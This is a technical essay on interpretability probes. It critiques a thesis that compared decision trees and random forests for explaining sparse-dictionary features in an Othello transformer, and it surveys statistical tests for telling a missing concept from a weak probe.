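
Allowing an eleventh question would make the class of trees large enough but leave the other two weaknesses in place. The greedy procedure would still have to pick the right squares ten times in a row without any gain to guide it. It would also need examples of all 2,048 patterns, which would take about 17,000 random positions on average.

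Alternatively, we could add the concept "an odd number of these squares is full" to the vocabulary. A tree with a single question would then be exact. The new concept adds no information, since the squares already determine the answer, but it does part of the probe's computation in advance, so it can replace additional capacity.

People add inputs of this kind without thinking of them as parity. An Othello game starts with four discs, and every move adds one, so if nobody has had to pass, it is White's turn exactly when the number of full squares is odd. On the 6×6 board, where the four centre squares are always full, "White to move" is the parity of the other 32 squares. A shallow tree given only which squares are full or empty would have great difficulty computing this, but a researcher would simply add whose turn it is to the list of inputs.

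### Sloping boundaries and other simple probes

Trees also have trouble with comparisons between two quantities. An ordinary tree splits on one variable at a time, so on a plot of two variables it can draw only horizontal and vertical boundaries. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that such a tree has to break up even a simple boundary like y = x into many if-then rules, which are about as informative to a person as a neural network's weights.

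Suppose x and y are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the feature is active when y is greater than x. A tree can cut the range of x into k equal strips and use one threshold for y in each. The resulting staircase misclassifies 1/(4k) of the points, so an error of 1% takes 25 strips and 50 rules, and halving the error doubles the number of rules. In Othello, "the player to move is ahead" is a comparison of this kind if the vocabulary lists each player's number of discs. If the difference between the two counts is added to the vocabulary, the tree needs only one question. Another option is to change the probe to an oblique tree, which can make cuts at any angle. According to Louppe, oblique trees are smaller than ordinary trees and just as accurate, but finding the best cut often takes more computation.

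A linear probe handles this comparison easily, and its lasso version is useful when the vocabulary is large. The lasso chooses weights that minimise the squared error plus λ Σ|w_j|, a penalty that sets most of the weights to exactly zero. This lets it pick out a few relevant concepts from hundreds with comparatively little data, but it can still fit only linear functions. In the exclusive-or example, neither concept is correlated with the feature, so with enough data the lasso sets both weights to zero and its R-squared is 0, even though a linear classifier could reach 75% accuracy.

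Rule learners look for short conjunctions such as "A and not B" and join them with "or". Exclusive-or needs only two such rules, but the majority of 21 squares needs 352,716 rules with 11 conditions each, and the parity of 11 squares needs 1,024. A learner that builds its rules one condition at a time can also fail on exclusive-or, as a greedy tree can, because "A" alone predicts it no better than chance.

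### Features that respond to absence

A decision tree can easily represent the "not" in "A and not B", since every question has a "no" branch, but the "not" is a problem for methods that explain a feature by looking at what is present when the feature is active. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in image classifiers. It defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. A network can do this by giving the neuron a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept, and some other input that keeps the activation up when the concept is absent. In one example, a classifier recognises an Irish setter partly by the absence of other breeds' snouts.

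Two of the most common explanation methods miss this in their standard form. Attribution methods measure how much each part of an image contributed to an activation, so they can't highlight something that isn't in the image. Feature visualisation searches for inputs that activate a neuron as strongly as possible, and those inputs will contain as little as possible of whatever suppresses it. Hesse and colleagues change each method slightly. They calculate attributions for a class on images of other classes, where the suppressing concept is more likely to appear. They also search for inputs that minimise the neuron's value before the activation function, because ReLU would turn all negative values into zero.

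To test whether the inputs they found suppress neurons, they took the 100 images that most strongly activated each channel in a late layer and pasted a small patch into a random corner. In the network VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random one. With a patch from the images that activated the channel least, it fell to 0.94. Patches based on an earlier method, which searches for logical formulas containing "not", had barely more effect than random ones. In that method, "not" means that a neuron's active regions don't overlap with the concept, which can be true even if the concept has no influence on the neuron.

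Overlooking a model's use of a feature's absence as evidence can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on images of skin lesions in which every benign case, and no malignant one, contained a coloured patch. They then trained it to ignore the patch as evidence for "benign". It still classified only 17% of malignant cases correctly when they contained the patch, apparently because it treated the patch's absence as evidence of malignancy. Penalising the use of both the patch's presence and its absence raised this to 43%.

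"Absent" here means absent from the image. Snouts and coloured patches are familiar concepts, so a neuron that responds to their absence is not evidence of a concept unknown to humans. If the vocabulary includes "another breed's snout is visible", a tree can use the answer "no" as easily as "yes". An explanation method that considers only what is present would fail on the same neuron because of its own limitation. The experiments cover only image classifiers, so it is uncertain how often language models or Othello networks have such neurons.

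### Reading a forest

A tree's prediction is easy to explain because it follows from the answers along a single path. In a forest of a hundred trees of depth ten, an "active" prediction by majority vote depends on at least 51 paths with up to ten conditions each. Translating the whole forest into a list of rules doesn't always help, because Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) prove in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* that the list can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the forest.

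They look for shorter reasons for individual predictions instead. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about the input that guarantees the forest's prediction, and removing any of those facts would lose the guarantee. In their example, three small trees identify *Cattleya* orchids from four properties. The forest classifies a plant with all four as a *Cattleya*, and combining the paths of the trees that voted for this gives a reason that includes all four properties. But it is enough that the plant has fragrant flowers and is sympodial, a term that describes how its stems grow.

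Such reasons can be hard to find. For a single tree, we can quickly check whether a set of facts guarantees the verdict, but for a forest this problem is coNP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. Audemard and colleagues propose a compromise called a majoritary reason, a set of facts that guarantees the individual votes of more than half the trees. A simple procedure finds one by dropping facts one at a time, as long as the remaining facts still guarantee the individual votes of a majority. The result may include unnecessary facts. For the orchid, every majoritary reason has three properties, although two of them can be enough to guarantee the forest's verdict.

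*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) shows how to list all the sufficient reasons for a prediction, at least for small forests. The method converts a forest into a logical circuit that sorts the trees' votes. The circuit repeatedly replaces two votes a and b with "a or b" and "a and b", which moves the positive votes to the front. The middle output then shows whether at least half of the votes are positive. A further conversion produces graphs from which a program can extract the reasons.

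For 13 of the 19 datasets they tested, a prediction had fewer than ten sufficient reasons on average. The highest average was 761, for a forest of only 16 trees on a dataset with 34 variables. The conversion can also take a lot of computation. One forest with 403 nodes became graphs averaging 2.6 million nodes per class, and converting it took about 53 minutes per class. Their trees were at most four questions deep, and no dataset had more than 34 variables, so a hundred trees of depth ten on 700 facts would be much larger than anything they tried.

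Even a complete list of reasons would explain only one prediction, and a researcher who wants to know what a feature responds to needs a rule that covers all inputs. A forest is therefore more useful for checking whether the vocabulary contains the information than for explaining the feature. Researchers can still use its individual predictions to design experiments. Ji and Darwiche found that, in every dataset they tested, changing fewer than two variables on average was enough to reverse a forest's prediction. A researcher could make such a change to an input and see whether the network's feature changes too. This would take some care in Othello, because moving or flipping a single disc changes many of the 700 facts at once.

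## Decision trees against random forests on an Othello transformer

Zhang's master's thesis in statistics (UCLA, March 2026) uses random forests to check whether a vocabulary is good enough to explain learned features. It fits both a decision tree and a random forest to more than 12,000 features and classifies each feature by which of the two succeeds. Zhang concludes that the vocabulary is the main obstacle to explaining the remaining features and that the predictor's capacity rarely matters, but the thesis's results support this less well than its summary suggests.

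### The network and its dictionaries

The network has six layers, numbered 0 to 5. Zhang generated about 5.7 million random games, averaging 32 moves each, and kept a tenth for validation. To grade the network in a position with k legal moves, Zhang took the k moves the network rated most likely and checked what share were legal. On average, 99.62% were, so the network has learned the rules almost perfectly.

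Each layer has a transcoder for its MLP and an SAE for the residual stream at its output, making twelve dictionaries with 8,192 entries each. An entry is zero unless its input exceeds its own learned threshold. Zhang first tried a design that keeps a fixed number of the largest values, but it activated too many entries in simple positions and made them harder to interpret. With learned thresholds, about 15 entries are active in a simple position and about 40 in a complicated middlegame position.

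Most dictionary entries are never active. The transcoders have between 543 and 3,151 live entries per layer and the SAEs have between 532 and 5,156, with the most in layer 5 for both. On average, 228 transcoder entries are active at once in layer 5, compared with 10 to 30 in the earlier layers. Inserting any one dictionary lowers the network's accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points, which Zhang takes as evidence that the hard features are not artefacts of poor training.

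### The 700 facts

The vocabulary describes the board twice, once by colour (black or white) and once by owner (the current player or the opponent). With 36 squares, this takes 144 yes-or-no facts. Another 36 give the square of the latest move, 36 give the discs it flipped, and up to 216 give the squares of the six moves before it. That makes 432 facts. The other 270 or so include which squares have appeared in the game so far, along with a range of derived facts:

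- the directions in which the latest move flipped discs, and its row and column;
- which neighbouring squares are occupied, and the patterns along the lines through the move;
- the phase of the game and the total numbers of discs;
- the number of legal moves and how they are distributed over the board;
- the state of the corners, edges and other regions.

The first 144 facts alone determine the board and whose turn it is, so any feature that depends only on these has zero irreducible error.

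However, many of the derived facts are about the move just played, while the network has to predict the next one. Zhang describes the facts about legal moves only as counts and a spatial distribution, so the list may have no entry for "a move to square 2 is legal".

### Fitting and classifying

For each live feature, Zhang collected equal numbers of positions where it was active and inactive, then replayed the games to calculate the facts. Zhang excluded features with fewer than three examples of either kind as too rare to analyse. This removed 28% of live transcoder entries and 22% of live SAE entries, including more than half of those in layer 0 of the transcoder.

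Zhang then fitted trees of increasing depth, up to ten questions, and kept the shallowest one that reached an F1 of 0.99 on validation data, or the best-scoring tree if none did. The forests had 100 trees with the same maximum depth and used the same facts. A threshold of 0.9 gives four classes.

| Class | Tree above 0.9? | Forest above 0.9? | Transcoder features | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
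| Simple | yes | yes | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Complex but Explainable | no | yes | 13.3% | 7.7% |
| Feature Insufficient | no | no | 13.1% | 20.0% |
| DT Superior | yes | no | about 2.7% | about 2% |

"DT" stands for decision tree, and the shares in the last row are what remains after subtracting the other three.

Zhang argues from these shares that a single tree is usually enough, that forests add little, and that Feature Insufficient is the most common kind of failure. The last claim is slightly wrong for the transcoders, where 13.1% of features are Feature Insufficient and 13.3% are explained by a forest but not a tree. We need to decide between a missing concept and a weak probe only for the features on which the tree fails. The forest succeeds on half of these for the transcoders and 28% for the SAEs, so a stronger probe was enough for many of them.

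### How the scores change with depth

Zhang also reports the trees' scores for each layer. The percentages in the next table follow from those counts.

| Layer | Transcoder features analysed | Above 0.99 | Above 0.90 | SAE features analysed | Above 0.99 | Above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 617 | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 714 | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 663 | 20.7% | 63.8% |
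| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 351 | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 460 | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 4,108 | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| All | 5,725 | 7.2% | 66.7% | 6,913 | 13.6% | 49.8% |

At the 0.99 threshold, the share of explained features falls with every layer. Many early features record simple facts about the game. One in layer 0 is active when neither square 27 nor square 22 has been played, and a tree with one question predicts it perfectly. Zhang suggests that layers 1 and 2 combine such facts into patterns, and that layers 3 to 5 compute which moves are legal by checking several directions for flanked discs.

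At the 0.90 threshold, the transcoder's share falls to 48.7% in layer 3 and then rises to 70.8% in layer 5, while the SAE's share is highest in the middle layers. Neither share declines steadily with depth, so the claim that deeper features are harder to explain depends partly on how good an explanation has to be.

The overall verdict also depends on the threshold. The abstract describes more than 70% of features as "fully explained by a single tree", but a score of 0.9 on balanced data means that roughly one prediction in ten is wrong. Only about 7% of transcoder features and 14% of SAE features pass 0.99. Zhang does not report how many features the forests raise above 0.99, so we can't tell how the features would divide among the four classes at that threshold.

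Layer 5 supplies 51% of the transcoder features and 59% of the SAE features, so the pooled shares mostly reflect that layer. Zhang says that most of its transcoder features with a score above 0.90 are fit moderately well by deep trees that people can't really understand. Many features in the Simple class are therefore simple only in that one tree can predict them.

Counting every transcoder entry equally also gives rare and redundant entries as much weight as important ones. In another experiment, Zhang removed the least active entries from each layer, stopping before accuracy fell below 99.5%, or below the layer's usual accuracy if that was lower. This left 2,605 entries across the six layers. Layer 5 had 800 of them (31%), and only two of those had a tree score above 0.99. Duplicates also inflate some counts. For example, the entry that detects full corners and edges has 29 duplicates.

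### A mismatch between the two sets of results

Every Simple feature has a tree score above 0.9. If the table of tree scores describes the same trees and features, the share of Simple features can't be higher than the share the table lists above 0.90. But 70.3% of SAE features are Simple, and only 49.8% have a tree score above 0.90. Adding the DT Superior features, which also have tree scores above 0.9, widens the gap to more than 22 percentage points. For the transcoders, the same comparison gives about 74% and 66.7%.

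The two analyses include slightly different numbers of features, but the SAE totals differ by only 19 out of roughly 6,900, far too few to explain the gap. The thesis does not mention the gap, but Zhang may have drawn new samples or fitted the trees differently for the comparison with forests.

It affects at least one of the thesis's conclusions. Zhang reports that SAEs have cleaner features than transcoders in layers 0 to 4, where 85.4% of SAE features are Simple compared with 68.5% of transcoder features. But the table of tree scores gives 59.3% for SAEs and 62.4% for transcoders in the same layers, so the transcoders score slightly higher. The 20.0% figure for Feature Insufficient in the SAEs is also risky to rely on, since the same analysis produced it.

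### Five features from layer 4

Zhang inspected five transcoder features by hand, including N6674. None of them is labelled Simple.

| Feature | Active examples | Tree F1 | Forest F1 | Zhang's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N8007 | 50 | 0.889 | 1.000 | Complex but Explainable |
| N6482 | 158 | 0.759 | 0.933 | Complex but Explainable |
| N6674 | 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.863 | Feature Insufficient |
| N4431 | 30 | 1.000 | 0.929 | DT Superior |
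| N7706 | 71 | 0.923 | 0.833 | DT Superior |

N4431 is in the wrong class. Both of its scores are above 0.9, so by Zhang's definition it is Simple.

According to Zhang, N8007 requires a conjunction of at least four facts. A tree can represent one with four facts using four successive splits, and these trees were allowed up to ten. If the description is right and the conjunction has no more than ten facts, the tree's lower score must come from the search for splits or from the small number of examples. The forest probably did better because averaging made its predictions more stable, and we don't need to assume the feature was too complex for a single tree.

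The scores for the rarer features are also imprecise. Zhang does not give the size of the validation sets, but if one contained seven of N7706's 71 active examples, a predictor that found six of them with no false alarms would have an F1 of 0.923, and one that found five with no false alarms would have 0.833. The tree scored exactly 0.923 and the forest 0.833, so the difference between them could be a single example. Zhang attributes the forest's lower scores on N7706 and N4431 to overfitting. Another possible cause is the random choice of candidate facts at each split, which may often leave out the one that matters.

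N6674 has many more examples, although Zhang seems to have capped the sample at 1,000, given the round number. An equal number of inactive positions would bring the total to 2,000, or about two for each leaf of a full tree of depth ten, which is very little data for learning a complicated rule. The forest still closed a quarter of the gap between the tree's score and a perfect one, which Zhang calls a marginal improvement.

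The classification does not depend on how much a forest improves a feature's score. A feature whose score rose from 0.89 to 0.91 would count as Complex but Explainable, while one whose score rose from 0.50 to 0.89 would count as Feature Insufficient, despite the much larger improvement.

### What a forest's success and failure can show

A forest's error on new positions is an upper limit on the irreducible error R*. If a forest predicts a feature almost perfectly on positions it was not trained on, the vocabulary must contain nearly all the information needed. This conclusion applies only to positions like those in the test set, which here come from random games, and it requires a large enough test set. If the test set has only ten active examples and the forest finds them all, its true recall could still be as low as about 74%.

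A forest's failure also gives only an upper limit on the irreducible error. N6674's forest score of 0.863 corresponds to an error of about 13.7% on balanced data if misses and false alarms are equally common, so its irreducible error could be anywhere from zero to that figure. "Feature Insufficient" is therefore a stronger label than the test supports.

The tree's score doesn't help much either, because the two predictors share too many weaknesses. Both test one fact at a time, stop after ten tests and choose their tests greedily. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) prove in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* how serious a weakness greedy search can be. They consider d independent inputs, each equally likely to be yes or no, and a target that depends on only a few of them. If we code the answers as +1 and −1, any such target is a weighted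 sum of products of inputs.

Whether greedy training works depends on whether we can put these products in an order where each one introduces at most one new input. This is possible for

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

because the third product adds only x₃ to the inputs that have already appeared. It is impossible for exclusive-or, which is the single product x₁x₂ and introduces two inputs at once. When such an order exists, and the weights don't happen to cancel out in special ways, the number of examples that a greedy tree needs grows only with the logarithm of d. When there is no such order, the number grows exponentially with d. Tan and colleagues show that this second result also holds for random forests. A tree with the best possible fit, if we could find it, would need few examples in both cases.

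Their result also covers targets close to the impossible case. Take αx₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where α is small. If α were zero, the last product would introduce x₁ and x₃ together. As α shrinks, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/α² until it reaches the exponential limit, so halving α roughly quadruples that number. A forest trained on 2,000 positions could therefore fail to learn a feature that the same procedure would learn from 200,000.

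The theorem is only a rough guide here because Othello facts are neither independent nor evenly balanced. It suggests that greedy search is not the main difficulty with features for legal moves. A flanking pattern is a conjunction, such as "the opponent has square 8 and I have square 14". A conjunction written as a sum of products has a term for each input alone, so a suitable order exists.

The limit of ten questions is a more likely problem for these features. For example, a move to square 2, on the top edge of the board, can flank discs along five lines, and any one of ten patterns makes it legal. If we check that square 2 is empty and then work outward along each line, asking whether each disc is the opponent's or our own, we may need up to 21 questions. Most positions take far fewer, so a tree of depth ten could still be right most of the time. A forest might do somewhat better, but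 each of its trees has the same limit.

Zhang's interpretation of the late layers fits this explanation. If the hard features there mostly concern flips and legal moves, as the thesis suggests, they can be determined from the board and the latest move, which are both in the vocabulary. The forest would then fail because of its limited capacity, and the missing entries would be familiar concepts such as "a move to square 2 is legal". Adding them would probably help, so Zhang's advice to enrich the vocabulary is reasonable even if the existing facts already contain all the necessary information. But the results do not establish that the vocabulary is the bottleneck.

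### How balanced data can hide a missing concept

A weak probe can make a vocabulary look insufficient when it isn't, and balancing the data can make an insufficient vocabulary look adequate.

Suppose a feature is active when A, B and C all hold, and the three facts are independent and each true half the time. If C is missing from the vocabulary, the best available rule is "A and B". In 800 typical positions, the feature is active in 100, and the rule predicts that it is active in 200. The rule covers every active position, but half of its "active" predictions are wrong, so its recall is 1, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.667.

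On 700 active and 700 inactive positions, the same rule finds all 700 active ones. A and B both hold in one in seven inactive positions, so the rule also produces 100 false alarms. Precision rises to 700/800, or 0.875, and F1 rises to 0.933. If a forest finds the same rule as the tree, the feature now counts as Simple, even though the vocabulary lacks one of the three facts that define it.

The effect is stronger for rarer features. A rule that covers every active case but is twice as broad as the feature always has an F1 of 0.667 at natural rates. On balanced data, its F1 approaches 1 as the feature becomes rarer, because the rule's false alarms make up a smaller share of inactive positions. The rule scores 0.983 if the feature is active in one position in thirty, about the average for live transcoder entries in layer 4. It passes even the 0.99 threshold if the feature is active in fewer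 than about 2% of positions.

At the 0.9 threshold, the rule can be much broader than that. A rule that catches every active case and also fires on a fifth of inactive ones has an F1 of 0.909 on balanced data. If the feature is active in one position in thirty in ordinary play, only about 15% of the rule's "active" predictions there would be right, and its F1 would be 0.26.

It is unclear whether this affects Zhang's scores. The thesis describes collecting balanced examples and then selecting trees by "validation F1", and it bases the four classes on "generalization F1", but it does not say whether the validation examples were also balanced. The simplest reading is that they came from the same balanced sample. If so, the scores overstate how well the rules describe ordinary games, and some features in the Simple class may lack a concept.

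Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, warn against this kind of testing. They accept that researchers may thin out the more common class in training data, but doing the same to test data makes precision and F1 look better than they would be in practice. They also give a correction. If the positive class makes up a share p_test of the test data and p_real of real cases, then with TP hits and FP false alarms

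adjusted precision = (p_real/p_test)·TP / [(p_real/p_test)·TP + ((1 − p_real)/(1 − p_test))·FP].

In the example, p_test is 1/2 and p_real is 1/8, so the 700 hits and the 100 false alarms each have a weighted total of 175. Precision goes back to 0.5 and F1 to 0.667. Zhang could correct the published scores this way using each feature's precision, recall and natural frequency, without fitting new trees.

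One argument for balanced test data is that F1 depends on how common the positive class is. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, criticises F1 for this and for ignoring correct negative predictions. Balancing the data removes the dependence and makes features easier to compare across layers.

But to judge whether a description is too broad, we need to know how frequent false alarms are relative to hits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests whether metrics detect this problem by doubling the number of inputs that a correct concept covers, choosing the extra ones at random. A good metric should then give a lower score. In experiments on real neurons and probe outputs, F1 fell noticeably in 99.8% of cases. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on active and inactive inputs, fell noticeably in only 54%. Correlation passed the test on ordinary data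 but failed when half of the inputs came from those that activated the neuron most strongly. The paper did not test F1 on such samples, but the rule "A and B" above is too broad in the same way, since it covers twice as many positions as the feature.

Overly broad explanations are a known problem in language models too. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" got a high score on an earlier automated test because the test depended mostly on recall. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also find that automatic explanations tend to be too broad, and they look for inactive examples that closely resemble active ones. For the explanation "A and B", these would be positions where A and B hold but the feature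 is inactive. Such positions are rare in a balanced sample when the feature is rare.

The weak forests and the balanced data therefore bias Zhang's result in opposite directions. Some features in the Feature Insufficient class may need only a better probe, and some in the Simple class may lack a concept. These errors may not cancel out, so 13.1% and 20.0% are not reliable estimates of the share of features that the vocabulary fails to cover.

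### Limitations and replication

Zhang acknowledges that trees can't capture concepts whose boundaries cut across several facts at once, and that the comparison with forests only partly addresses this. Zhang also lists the small board, the hand-made vocabulary and the duplicate entries among the thesis's limitations, but does not discuss the effect of balanced data on F1 or the possibility that a forest could fail even though the facts are sufficient.

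The comparison between trees and forests appears to have no published replication, and the thesis does not link to any code. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) uses linear probes and SAEs on a larger, eight-layer Othello network that plays on the standard 8×8 board, but it is about detecting rule violations. Repeating Zhang's comparison on such a network would show whether the shares depend on the small board, but resolving the mismatch in the SAE results would require the original features and the scores of the individual trees.

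## Tests that can tell a missing concept from a weak probe

Zhang's comparison changes only the probe. A more informative experiment would change the vocabulary as well.

### Varying the vocabulary and the probe

The simplest test fits a weak and a strong probe to a feature using the original vocabulary, and another of each using an enlarged vocabulary. The weak probe could be a decision tree of depth ten, and the strong one a neural network trained on plenty of data. A probe succeeds if it scores high on inputs that were not used to fit it. The table covers features for which the weak probe fails with the original vocabulary.

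| Strong probe, original vocabulary | Weak probe, enlarged vocabulary | Strong probe, enlarged vocabulary | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | fails | succeeds | The original facts suffice, but the weak probe cannot combine them. The added concepts don't help it. |
| succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | The original facts suffice, and an added concept replaces a computation that the weak probe could not do. |
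| fails | succeeds | succeeds | An added concept matters, either because it supplies information or because it replaces a computation that neither probe could do. |
| fails | fails | succeeds | The feature needs both an added concept and a strong probe. |
| fails | fails | fails | No verdict. The right concept may still be missing, or both probes may be too weak. |

If the strong probe succeeds with the original vocabulary but fails with the enlarged one, it probably has too little data for the extra inputs.

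No pattern in the table proves that information is missing, because every failure is the failure of a particular probe. This includes the pattern in the third row. Adding parity to the list, for example, turns failure into success even though the squares already determined the answer. Proving that information is missing requires same-description pairs.

### Searching for same-description pairs

To search for pairs, we record the description and the feature's value for many inputs and group the inputs by description. If a group contains both active and inactive cases, every probe gets at least the rarer cases wrong. With n₁(v) active and n₀(v) inactive inputs under description v, and N inputs in total, the lowest possible error on the sample is

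(1/N) Σ min(n₁(v), n₀(v)),

where the sum runs over all descriptions. Suppose 1,000 inputs have only three descriptions between them. The first covers 500 inputs, all active, the second covers 300, of which 30 are active, and the third covers 200, of which 120 are active. Then every probe gets at least 0 + 30 + 80 inputs wrong, or 11%.

This figure tends to underestimate the irreducible error R*, because a description that occurs only once adds nothing to the sum, however uncertain the feature is given that description. With 700 facts, most descriptions from the middle of a game will occur only once, even in a large sample, so a result of zero is very little evidence that R* is low.

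One remedy is to start with only the 144 facts that describe the board, since two games agree on these much more often than on all 700. If a feature always has the same value in games with the same board and player, the 144 facts are enough to determine it, and so is any longer list that includes them. If the value sometimes differs, we can add the latest move, then the moves before it, and see whether the differences disappear.

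We can also construct pairs of games to test. A program can take a game, swap two moves by the same player and replay it. The two games form a pair if every move is still legal and the boards match afterwards. For example, Black can swap the moves to 13 and 8 around White's move to 7, or, by symmetry, the moves to 22 and 27 around White's move to 28. One random game in twelve opens with one of these four sequences, so we can immediately write down a partner for about 475,000 of Zhang's 5.7 million games. From the tenth move on, the two games in each pair match on all the facts that Zhang describes.

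Constructed pairs only test whether the feature depends on the order of the swapped moves, so agreement in all of them does not rule out some other omission. Disagreement can also mislead, because the network tracks the board imperfectly and two histories of the same board may produce slightly different activations. If these fall on either side of an entry's threshold, the pair is genuine and no probe could predict the difference from the facts, but the difference does not merit a concept of its own. It therefore helps to check whether the activation jumps from zero to its typical strength or only just passes the threshold.

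### Lack of fit, Bayes error and noise ceilings

Statisticians have long used repeated measurements to separate a bad model from unpredictable data. The online handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a lack-of-fit test that splits a regression model's error in two. Let y_ij be the j-th measurement under condition i, ȳ_i the average of the n_i measurements under that condition, and ŷ_i the model's prediction. Then

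Σ(y_ij − ŷ_i)² = Σ(y_ij − ȳ_i)² + Σ n_i(ȳ_i − ŷ_i)².

The first term on the right is the pure error, the scatter among repeated measurements, and the second is the lack of fit. A better model of the conditions could remove only the lack of fit. If we treat each description as a condition, pure error corresponds to the vocabulary's irreducible error, and lack of fit corresponds to the probe's approximation and estimation error.

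For example, suppose two descriptions are equally common. A feature takes the values 0 and 2 equally often under the first, and 6 and 8 equally often under the second. A probe predicts 3 for the first and 7 for the second. Its average squared error is 3, of which 1 is pure error and 2 is lack of fit. So a third of the error comes from the vocabulary and the rest from the probe.

The test adjusts each of the two terms for the number of conditions, measurements and model parameters, then compares them to judge whether the lack of fit is larger than chance would produce. It usually assumes that repeated measurements scatter randomly and equally across conditions. Inside a network, the scatter comes from facts that the vocabulary omits, so this assumption may not hold, and the split into two terms is more trustworthy than the p-value.

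Statisticians also have to work with data that lack exact repeats. *Testing linear regression function adequacy without replication* (1985) generalises the test to such data, and Christensen (1989), in *Lack-of-Fit Tests Based on Near or Exact Replicates*, modifies that approximate test into an exact one. Christensen distinguishes lack of fit between clusters of near repeats from lack of fit within them, and warns that a mixture of the two can be difficult or impossible to detect. In Othello, two positions that agree on 690 of the 700 facts would be near repeats. If a feature differs between them, one of the ten remaining facts may be the reason. Changing a single disc can make a move legal, so near pairs are much weaker evidence than exact ones.

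Machine-learning researchers call R* the Bayes error, and pairs also give a simple way to estimate it. Draw an input at random, then draw a second one at random from those with the same description. If the feature is active with probability η under that description, the two disagree with probability 2η(1 − η). This is at least as large as the smaller of η and 1 − η, and at most twice as large. Averaging over descriptions gives

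D/2 ≤ R* ≤ D,

where D is the overall rate of disagreement. If 4% of pairs disagree, the irreducible error is between 2% and 4%. If none of 3,000 independent pairs disagree, we can be 95% confident that D, and therefore R*, is below about 0.1%. Nearest-neighbour estimates of Bayes error use the most similar input available in place of an exact match. With 700 facts, the most similar input may still be quite different, and the estimate will then tend to be too high.

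Neuroscientists face the same issue when they predict a biological neuron's response to an image or a sound. The neuron responds somewhat differently each time they present the same stimulus, and no model of the stimulus can predict that variation. They estimate the variation from repeated presentations and call the best achievable score the noise ceiling. An artificial network normally gives the same activation every time it receives the same input, so the ceiling for predicting from the raw input is an R-squared of 1. To find the ceiling for a vocabulary, we have to compare activations across inputs that share the same description but differ in other ways. A probe with an R-squared of 0.6 explains 75% of the predictable variance if the ceiling is 0.8, but only 60% if the ceiling is 1.

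### Score curves

We need more than one score to find out what limits a probe. We can refit it with twice as much data, then four times as much, and repeat this with deeper trees or larger networks. At each step we score it on its training inputs and on fresh ones. If it does well on the training inputs and badly on the fresh ones, more data should help. If it does badly on both, the cause may be the class of functions, the search or the vocabulary.

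Sometimes we can extrapolate a probe's error to larger training sets. Suppose the error on fresh inputs is 20% with 1,000 training examples, 14% with 4,000 and 11% with 16,000. The second fourfold increase removed half as much error as the first, and if this pattern continues, the error will approach 8%. When several different kinds of probe level off at the same error, that level is a plausible estimate of R*.

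However, a flat curve can also mean that the probe has not yet started to learn. Tan and colleagues proved that greedy trees and forests can need exponentially many examples for some features, so their curves may look flat at every practical sample size. The test is therefore worth repeating with a neural network, which is not built from greedily chosen splits, although parity is difficult for neural networks too.

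Zhang ran part of this test by increasing tree depth up to ten. Most features with an F1 score above 0.99 needed four questions or fewer. But in layer 4, which contains N6674, 74% of the features that Zhang counts as interpretable needed trees of depth five to ten. Trying trees of depth 15 or 20 with correspondingly more data would therefore be an obvious next step.

### Longer formulas with the same concepts

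The best-documented measurements of how a probe's explanation score changes with its capacity come from image classifiers. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) explained neurons with formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" and measured how the score changed with the number of concepts allowed in a formula. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, using 1,105 concepts with pixel-level labels. They counted a neuron as active on the 0.5% of pixels where its value was highest.

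Their score is intersection over union (IoU): the number of pixels where the unit is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. IoU never exceeds F1 and is often much lower. The two are related by

F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU),

so the forest's F1 of 0.863 on N6674 corresponds to an IoU of 0.759.

The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept per unit to 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas brought little further improvement. For unit 106, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with three concepts reached 0.12, and one with ten, which covered sports fields in general apart from football fields, reached 0.17. "Bullring" was a poor explanation mainly because it was too short.

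Even the ten-concept formulas leave most of the units' behaviour unexplained. Mu and Andreas suggest that the rest could be noise, mistakes by the neurons, or unlabelled concepts. For one unit, the best three-concept formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". They interpret the unit as a detector for vertical rails, a familiar concept that was not on the list of labelled concepts.

They also tested a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The vocabulary was mainly individual words and parts of speech, and the scores were still rising when formulas exceeded thirty concepts. A researcher who stopped at five or ten concepts would have blamed the vocabulary for some errors that longer formulas could remove.

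The search for formulas is another possible weakness. Mu and Andreas used beam search, which extends only the ten best formulas at each length. Like a greedy tree, it can discard the start of a good formula because that start scores poorly on its own. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) introduced a faster search that is guaranteed to find the best formula, but only among those inside the beam.

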